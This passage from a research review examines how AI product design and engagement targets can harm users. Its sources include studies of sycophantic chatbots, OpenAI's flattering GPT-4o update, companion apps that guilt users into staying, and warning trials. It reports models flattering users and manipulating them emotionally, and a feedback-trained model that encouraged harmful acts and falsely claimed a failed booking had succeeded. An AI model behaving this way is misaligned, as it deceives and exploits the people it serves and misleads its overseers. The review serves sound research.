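Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils didn't seem to realise it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Practice scores would have misled their teachers too, since both AI groups did much better than the control group while they had AI help.

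This is strong evidence that a product's design can cause or prevent harm to its users, because both versions used the same model. It doesn't show that hints alone made the difference, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material. GPT Tutor's users did far better in practice sessions, but they did no better in the exam than pupils with textbooks.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did. That could reduce the harm, because pupils would see fewer wrong explanations, or increase it, because they would have less reason to check anything. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no reliable difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their effects on learning, but both models are now old.

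Newer work suggests that the problem remains. The title of an April 2026 paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, states a result much like the one for GPT Base. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* supports the other half of the Turkish result. It describes AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which rules barred the AI from giving answers and directed it towards strategy and reflection. This design helped students manage their own learning, but the mentoring also included safety rules and human oversight, so, as with GPT Tutor, the ban on answers was only one part of what the students received.

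### Useful on average and easy to ignore

Most suggestions are harmless, and many help. A clickable suggestion can show a beginner what a product does, and an offer to check a calculation may catch a mistake. Help from AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants in which those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who received none. People can also turn suggestions down, and Leib and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to discount advice, especially advice they didn't ask for.

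None of this rules out harm at scale. If a million people see a suggestion and 99% ignore it, 10,000 still act on it. Participants in the advice experiments were free to ignore what they read, yet average over-reporting doubled. Ignoring a suggestion also takes a little effort, which users must repeat after every answer if a chatbot always ends with an offer.

The argument fails more clearly when people don't recognise the content as a problem. Most of the people who built shop pages were happy with pages that contained deceptive designs, and pupils who used AI overestimated what they had learned. The customers who read a fake review never saw the conversation that produced it, so they could not turn down what the AI suggested.

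A better defence of suggestions is that many people who accept one would have made the same request anyway. The student with a deadline might have asked for the opening paragraphs without being offered them. Companies could check this with the randomised test described earlier for the edit button, switching off closing offers for half of users. Until they publish such tests, outsiders cannot tell how much of the harmful use that follows a suggestion is caused by it.

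Companies could reduce the risk without giving up suggestions altogether. A chatbot can offer a shopping list after a recipe, but after a question about self-harm it can offer nothing, or offer to find a helpline. Chrome had to recognise a Canvas course to show the homework button there, so Google could have used the same check to hide the button.

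## Engagement targets and the behaviour they reward

A chatbot that ends every answer with an offer of further help keeps people talking, and its maker may have a commercial reason to want that. Many companies judge their products partly by how much people use them, with engagement metrics such as daily users, session length or return visits. Such a metric can favour a harmful design even if nobody intends harm, because a feature that is bad for a few users may bring many others back.

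Engagement targets for chatbots often reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users to the detriment of truth or the users' own interests.

### From a business target to a harmful use

Suppose a company wants users to return more often. Its developers train several versions of a model, partly on users' ratings of earlier replies. They compare the versions in an A/B test, which shows each version to a random group of users, and release the winner to everyone. Users' ratings of the winner go into the next round of training, so a slight lean towards flattery can grow.

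In a hypothetical test, 100,000 people get version A of a product and another 100,000 get version B, which is more flattering. Each group includes 1,000 people who are in a crisis or prone to delusions. Version A harms 20 of these vulnerable people, for example by encouraging a false belief that makes them lose sleep and then their jobs, while version B harms 100. Everyone else given version B enjoys the flattery and uses the product slightly more.

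| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average days of use per week | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| People harmed | 20 | 100 |

Version B wins, and the 80 extra people harmed barely affect its average whatever they do. If they all quit, the average falls from 3.100 days to 3.098. If they all become obsessed and use the product every day, it rises to 3.103. Once the company releases version B to 500 million people, 400,000 more people are harmed at the same rates.

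A test of this size could detect the harm, because chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 20 versus 100. But someone would have to count the people harmed, and delusions are much harder to record than return visits. With only 2,000 people per version, the company would expect about two harmed users under version B and probably none under version A, so it could miss the difference even if it looked for it. Some harms also take longer to develop than a test lasts.

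### How OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI did much the same in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that during training the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes affecting memory and the freshness of the data, weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

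The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and relied on the users' reactions. It released the model over 24 and 25 April. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. After complaints, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

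*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure.

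Four unnamed employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version, which staff called HH. OpenAI says it measures "usage patterns", among other things, in such tests, but its account doesn't give the results. Three unnamed employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, although the company acknowledges that testers had doubts.

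OpenAI's documents show that it trained the model on ratings and released it because users liked it. Return visits may plausibly have influenced the decision to release it too, but that claim is less well supported. Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people.

Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had been worried since 2020, when the companion app Replika, which ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages and some users became distressed. Her remark is evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, but not of how the company chose HH.

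The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only about four days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The version that replaced it dated from late March and was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. A collection of cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

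OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, but they show that an average across all users can hide problems that affect a large number of people.

### What training on ratings can teach a model

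Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained to get high ratings from users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had other language models play users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and rate its replies. They then trained the model on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

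Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another task, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users rated it poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style task with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. Background notes about each user's character let it tell the two groups apart. The result held even when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

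A tester who resembles the 98% would see nothing wrong with such a model. The problem didn't show up in standard tests either, where the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved those scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the filtered model stopped lying about its success and started talking users out of the trip.

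The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of targeting can arise without anyone planning it, but it can't show how often such targeting happens in products. The models were also small by current standards, although the researchers found similar problems in a version of Google's Gemma 2 more than three times as large.

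A model can target a group only if it has some sign of who belongs to it. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) extends this work to a mixed population of users, some of whom are at fault in the situation they describe. Training for satisfaction could change how well a model distinguishes these users from the others, or it could make the model more willing to endorse anyone, which is the outcome in the paper's title. The paper also cites a theoretical result that when a model can't see a user's type, training on preferences optimises for an average across the types. Training might therefore lead a model to harm particular groups if it can see the relevant traits, and to agree more with users in general if it can't.

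*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes related problems in a live commercial chat product. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting, but found the predictions too easy to game to use directly in training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the score rewarded flattery. They also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give the thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so the score favoured long replies over asking what the user meant.

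The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This affects the model's behaviour less than training it directly on the predictions would. But if the top-ranked replies become training examples for the next version, what keeps people chatting still has some influence on how that version behaves.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy can also affect people who are not in crisis, and the person harmed may be someone they know. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but eleven models, including GPT-4o, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

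Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts.

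Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

Yet participants rated the affirming replies as better, and their stated likelihood of returning to the model was 13% higher. A company that compared the two models by ratings or return visits would choose the one that made users less likely to apologise. The people who went without an apology would not appear in its data unless they also used the product.

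The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Disapproving replies may therefore account for part of the gap, by making people more apologetic and less keen to return. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended just after reading or chatting, not whether they later made up with anyone or came back.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

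Companion chatbots give companies a more direct way to hold attention, because people often say goodbye before they leave, and the chatbot can respond while they are still there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of long conversations.

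De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. In five of them, 37.4% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics. GPT-4o wrote most of the user's side of the conversations, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". Each goodbye came after only four exchanges, so the audit measures how the apps respond to new users, and the results might differ in longer relationships.

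To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly different neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
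|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (described in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the clingier replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations reviewed, the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

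The extra time averaged at most about 80 seconds, and the participants were paid volunteers who had just started using the chatbot. These results are strong evidence that a single reply can delay someone's exit, but they provide little evidence about whether getting such replies every evening makes people dependent.

### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

The largest trial on that question in this group of studies is by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They had registered their questions in advance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*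 (2025), a companion paper, lists the outcomes as loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The assigned groups did not differ significantly. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported effects of voice, but the revised analysis does not support them. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

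That pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot, but it had only 183 participants, too few to detect small effects reliably, and it focused on how much participants saw the chatbot as human.

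In the MIT study, the people who added most to an engagement metric were, on average, doing worst. Even without knowing why, a company has little reason to take a rise in heavy use as a sign that users are benefiting.

### Memory, personas, voice and notifications

Voice is the best-tested of the features that might strengthen attachment. The MIT trial compared voice with text and found no significant difference over four weeks. There had been reason to expect one, since outside testers of ChatGPT's 2024 voice mode had told it "I'll miss you", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

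The evidence is mixed on whether giving a chatbot a warm persona causes harm. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies separately from their content, a warm, human-like tone did not change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. However, a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, summarised in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that training a model to be warmer made it more likely to agree with false claims in emotional conversations. Warmth may therefore do little harm as a style but still cause harm if training for it also changes which claims the model endorses.

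Memory lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation to the next. This makes the chatbot more useful, but memory could also supply the clues about a user's weaknesses that the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment relied on. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model to two randomly assigned groups, switching memory on for one, and comparing how often the model endorses bad decisions after a month.

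Manipulative farewells delay users who are leaving, and notifications can bring them back after they have left. A companion app can word a notification as a message from a friend who misses the user. None of the trials by Fang, Cheng or De Freitas and their colleagues varied notifications, so they do not estimate this effect. The features could also reinforce one another, for example if an app remembers that a user is lonely at night and sends notifications then.

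### The companies' case

One defence is that companies don't try to maximise the time people spend. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable, since someone who gets a good answer in two minutes and comes back tomorrow has gained something, even though that visit would count as a failure under a target based on minutes.

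But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that targeting return visits can reward flattery as well as usefulness. So a company can truthfully say it ignores time spent and still favour a sycophantic model. Some developers also measure something closer to time spent. For example, the score in *CharacterFlywheel* predicts whether the user will keep chatting.

Companies can also argue that their interests match their users', because abuse drives users away. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, because complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery and began using the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many of them believed OpenAI had made it agreeable to keep them engaged. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, replies in which the chatbot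 grabbed or pleaded with the user sharply raised people's intention to quit.

The same experiment contains the best evidence against this argument. "One more thing" kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. Companies seem to lose users when people notice and resent the manipulation, which leaves companies free to use subtler kinds.

Reducing sycophancy can also drive users away. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some people complained that it was cold. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A teenager's parents had sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, but the legal risk had not removed the pressure to grow.

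A third argument is that many people value companionship from a chatbot, and that adults should be free to choose it. Some OpenAI employees made this argument during the debate over Replika. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined discussions in five online communities of companion users, many of whom felt the loss of a companion as real. Abruptly changing a product can therefore hurt people too, even when the company does it for safety reasons.

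Grief at losing a companion is evidence of attachment, though, and people can become attached to things that are bad for them. The argument also supports companionship in general, not the particular methods apps use to prolong it. Flourish offered companionship without those methods, letting users leave in all 200 tests.

How a company earns money may affect which methods it chooses. Advertising brings in more money when people spend longer in an app. With a flat subscription, extra chatting uses computing power without adding revenue, although people with a strong habit are probably more likely to renew. De Freitas and colleagues' audit allows a rough comparison.

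| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes | Showed ads | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The two apps with the highest rates of manipulative replies showed ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Replika and Character.ai carried no ads and used manipulative replies in more than a quarter of cases. The audit can't isolate the effect of advertising because its six apps differ in many other ways, and it gives little reason to think that replacing ads with subscriptions would solve the problem. A company that offers both ad-supported and paid versions of the same companion could provide a better test by publishing how each responds when a user says goodbye.

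## Warnings, added friction and safer defaults

A company can try to reduce harmful use of its product by warning people, slowing them down, changing a default or removing a feature. Researchers have tested nudges far more often in health, saving and energy use than in AI products, and estimates of the average effect of nudges differ about tenfold.

### How large the effects of nudges are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 67%. Later that year, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and got an average of 0.04, with a range from zero to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share to only about 52%.

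Publication bias arises when only striking results reach journals. Small trials make it worse. With 100 people in each group and a starting rate of 50%, a difference has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 3 points, a trial reaches significance only when luck makes the effect look more than four times as large. A review of published trials then averages these exaggerated results.

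Maier and colleagues had to infer the missing results from the pattern of the published ones, which depends on assumptions about how results get selected. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) instead obtained all the trials that two large American "nudge units" had run for government bodies, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8% of its starting level. In a comparison sample from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%.

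DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in what the trials tested. The government units mostly reworded letters and emails and seldom changed a default.

The average effect of all nudges is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular one. Mertens and colleagues found the largest effects for nudges that change how a choice is structured, such as defaults. After the correction for publication bias, the evidence for these nudges was inconclusive, and the evidence for nudges that give people information pointed towards no average effect. Most nudges also encourage something useful that people have put off, such as a vaccination, and a person who wants to make a fake nude may be harder to influence.

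### Warnings to people seeking abusive images

The best evidence that warnings can stop such people comes from a trial whose participants didn't know they were being studied. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a men's fitness website with an advert for a fake pornography site. The advert offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 people who clicked on it were probably mostly young Australian men. About a third, chosen at random, went straight to the site's landing page, and the others first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

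Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning and 38% of those who saw the same text with a cartoon of a man being arrested. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for the text warning's 17-point effect is about 7 to 27 points, and the difference between the two warnings could easily be chance. In an earlier trial by the same team, which used an advert for "barely legal" pornography, 73% of visitors who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 50% of those who saw a warning about the law or police monitoring.

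These effects are many times larger than those in the government trials. That may be because the warnings appeared at the moment of decision and mentioned crime or the police, which few reminder letters do. But the trials were small, and the unwarned visitors saw no extra screen, so some warned visitors may have left because of the interruption rather than the message. Anyone who tried to enter got a maintenance notice, so the trial doesn't show how many would have uploaded a picture.

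Field studies cover far more people but have weaker comparisons. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From early 2021 the site showed a warning to anyone whose search suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that pointed people to an anonymous helpline. Almost 82% of the about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning had only one.

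Later papers report this as 82% of users, but the figure counts sessions, and a session was the history attached to a browser cookie. A session could last for months, and private browsing could split one person's searches into several sessions that each looked like a person who had stopped searching. Many people might also have searched only once even if they had seen no warning. Pornhub supplied no data from before the warnings began, so nobody can tell how many.

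The evidence on the chatbot is a little better, because Pornhub switched it off for four weeks. In July 2021, when the site had only the warning, 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered it. The figure was 80 in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 88 in July 2023, when it was off. These figures are consistent with a modest benefit from the chatbot. However, the measurements are a year apart, and the site had reworded the warning twice shortly before it switched the chatbot off.

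Google's warning on searches for child sexual abuse material used to focus on how to report it. In February 2025 Google switched to a warning that stressed the consequences of searching and offered confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had no warning during the study. After the change, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than the trend in the comparison countries would predict. People clicked a link to help in 0.73% of sessions.

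The 3.8 points measure the benefit of a better warning over an older one, so the effect of a warning compared with none could be larger. But Google did not assign countries at random, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of warnings separately from their layout on the dark web, which people reach through the anonymity software Tor. The researchers worked with the search engine Ahmia, which blocks searches for abuse material and shows a page about help instead. Over 70 days in late 2025, they tried eight persuasive messages and a neutral one, all in a new layout. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% before the trial to 15.67% during it.

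On seven of those days, each searcher saw a randomly assigned message. The neutral message had a click-through rate of 12.17%, which suggests that about half of the overall rise came from the new layout. The most effective message, which stressed that searching adds to the harm done to children, raised the rate to roughly 20%.

Searches for abuse material didn't detectably fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Ahmia had already shown warnings for years, and such searches had fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, so the people who still searched in 2025 may have been the hardest to deter.

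### Tests closer to generative AI

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings during ordinary chatbot use. They built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second model, which checks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. A small label under the reply shows whether the second model found any. The extension checked 45 frequent users' conversations for two weeks and showed the labels only in the second week.

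Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They challenged, checked or asked for sources after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the labels were on. Some seem to have relied on the tool instead of checking replies themselves, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

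The study had no control group. Participants earned up to $40 for rating the labels, so they probably gave the labels more attention than ordinary users would, which makes the weak effect on behaviour more telling. However, the study measured how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes, so it can't show whether a label would stop someone who wants something harmful.

Added friction changed behaviour more reliably, because users couldn't ignore it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* describes a test of six designs, in which 24 people wrote short paragraphs. One design rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and limited replies to about half the prompt's length. Another hid the reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and a third answered only with questions.

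All six designs made the work more demanding and gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Participants could later recall 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, and about 78% with the version that only asked questions. So friction can keep users from doing too little of their own thinking, as the hint-giving tutor did for Turkish pupils. But some participants got around it. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. People with a harmful aim would presumably try at least as hard to get around friction.

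*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three trials, with 1,628 people in total, of a ten-minute online course about sexual deepfakes and their victims. The course reduced belief in myths about deepfakes and partly reduced people's stated intentions to watch, share or make them. The effect on intentions to watch was still present one week to one month later. University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), which announced the course during the Grok controversy, reports the fall in intentions but doesn't mention that it was partial.

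A fake image can do harm even if viewers don't think it is real. A common nudge against misinformation could miss this harm because it only prompts people to think about accuracy. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, asked a random half of 525 Colombian participants to judge whether a neutral headline was true. This made them less willing to share a false headline about mpox, but had no significant effect on their willingness to share a fake video of a dog carrying a baby.

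The result doesn't show that accuracy prompts fail for all deepfakes, since people may not care whether a harmless, funny video is real. But someone who makes a fake nude already knows it is fake, so reminding them to think about accuracy is unlikely to help.

### What researchers have not yet counted

None of these studies measured harmful requests to a generative AI system. The table shows what each one counted and how that differs from misuse.

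| Research | What it counted | Distance from AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prichard and colleagues | Attempts to enter a fake site | Entering is a step short of uploading |
| Scanlan and colleagues; Umbach and colleagues | Repeat searches on one site | People could search elsewhere or come back later |
| Ó Ciardha and colleagues | Clicks on help links and total searches | A click doesn't show that the person stopped |
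| Elangovan and colleagues | Users' reactions to flawed replies | Most users wanted nothing harmful |
| *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* | Effort, memory and sense of ownership | The tasks were harmless writing exercises |
| *Deepfake/Real Harms* | Beliefs and stated intentions | People may not do what they say |
| Rojas-Constain | Stated willingness to share | The fake video was harmless |

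No published trial appears to have randomly assigned warnings inside an image generator or a chatbot and then counted harmful requests. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a similar method, randomly showing some participants a warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. But it measured how far their views moved, which is a harm to the user, rather than counting harmful requests. Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, describe even ordinary searches for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, as under-studied.

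Outside researchers would struggle to run the missing trial because harmful requests are rare. If 1% of users would make one, a trial would need about 17,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% cut, the relative fall that Prichard and colleagues found for the text warning. Detecting an 8% cut, the relative size of the average effect in the government trials, would take about 233,000 in each. Unlike a university, a large AI company could reach that many people in a day.

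### Fatigue, false alarms and displacement

People stop noticing warnings they see too often. On Pornhub, requests to the chatbot for information about help fell faster than the chatbot's appearances did, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it. In sessions with eight or more warnings, the last quarter of searches was no less likely to trigger a warning than the first quarter.

Fatigue is a stronger argument against frequent warnings than against rare ones. The Pornhub warning appeared after roughly one search in a thousand, while Elangovan and colleagues' extension flagged 44% of replies in its second week. Users rated about a third of the extension's labels that they assessed as unhelpful. Varying the message may help. Ahmia rotated its messages, and click rates didn't clearly decline over the 70 days. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, though, so many of the clicks may have come from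 people who had never seen the warnings.

When harmful requests are rare, most warnings can also be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 requests to a photo editor are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 900 harmful requests and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 85% of the warnings go to people who have done nothing wrong. Google has the same problem because people looking for news about abuse cases use some of the same search terms as people looking for abuse material. In March 2025, the arrest of a former Danish politician seems to have led to so many news searches that they distorted the study's data.

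A mistaken warning takes a few seconds of an innocent person's time, while a mistaken refusal stops them from finishing a legitimate task. A company can therefore justify a warning on weaker evidence than it would need for a refusal. Careful wording can also make a mistaken warning less insulting. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) describes an experiment on the social app Pigg Party, in which the company behind the app sent warnings to players whom a risk assessment had singled out before they had broken any rule. Likely offenders and likely victims got the same message, so receiving it didn't imply that a player was suspected of wrongdoing.

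Displacement is harder to assess because a person who gave up after the warning looks the same in Google's records as one who closed the page and opened Tor. Scanlan and colleagues found that people who came to Pornhub and immediately triggered a warning typically stayed and watched other videos. Some of them evidently accepted a legal substitute, but they could still have looked elsewhere later.

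Research on other crimes suggests that displacement is usually incomplete. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. It found displacement in 26% of the observations and the reverse, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27%. Most of those measures dealt with physical places, however, and displacement may be more common online because switching to another website takes less effort than finding another street to burgle.

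How much a measure burdens legitimate users depends mostly on how widely a company applies it. In the friction experiment, all six designs made the task slower, on average, than writing without AI. Few people would keep using an AI photo editor that was slower than editing without AI. A five-second pause on each of two million edits would take up about 2,800 hours, nearly all of it from people with harmless aims.

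A company can spare most harmless users the wait by adding the pause only to riskier edits, such as changes to the clothing of a person in someone else's photo. Some harmless users would still lose a few seconds, but the person in a faked nude may suffer for years and has no say in how the product works.

### From discouraging to refusing

Davis's scale helps compare how strongly the four kinds of change steer users. Paywalls and defaults have no fixed place on it because their effect depends on the user.

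| Change | Effect on the scale | Who can still go ahead | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Discourages | Anyone willing to click past it | A randomised trial, but on a fake image-sharing site |
| Paywall | Discourages people who could pay and refuses those who can't | Paying users | Fewer public images after Grok's limit, with other routes left open |
| Changed default | Discourages a user who can change it back and refuses one who can't | Whoever controls the setting | The tutoring experiment, for harm to the user |
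| Removed feature | Refuses by that route | Anyone who knows another route | No public before-and-after figures for Chrome's homework button |

A paywall filters people by their willingness to pay, which has little to do with whether their aims are harmful. The company gets a record of who the remaining misusers are, but it also earns money from them. For a student who wants to practise a language or a small charity that needs a poster, the paywall may be the most burdensome of the four measures.

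How well a default protects third parties depends mainly on whether the user who wants to harm them can switch it off. If new images are private until their maker publishes them, someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one more tap, so the default protects the classmate from carelessness but hardly at all from malice. A default that blocks any use of a person's likeness until that person agrees, as in Sora, protects the classmate even from a determined user of that product.

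Harm to the user is different because many people have mixed feelings about what they are doing. A student may want the answer tonight and also want to pass the exam in June. A tutor that starts with hints but gives the full solution on request discourages students from skipping the work but doesn't prevent it, which may be enough for some of them. The Turkish experiment tested a stricter design.

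Removing a button often restricts an action less than it seems to. If people can still reach the model through a menu or another app, the product has stopped encouraging the action but still allows it, perhaps while discouraging it. A guardrail in the model can cover every route at once, but it has to recognise the request, and X's later block on revealing edits missed some. In the cheating experiments, a ban that named the exact lie usually worked better than a general reminder about honesty.

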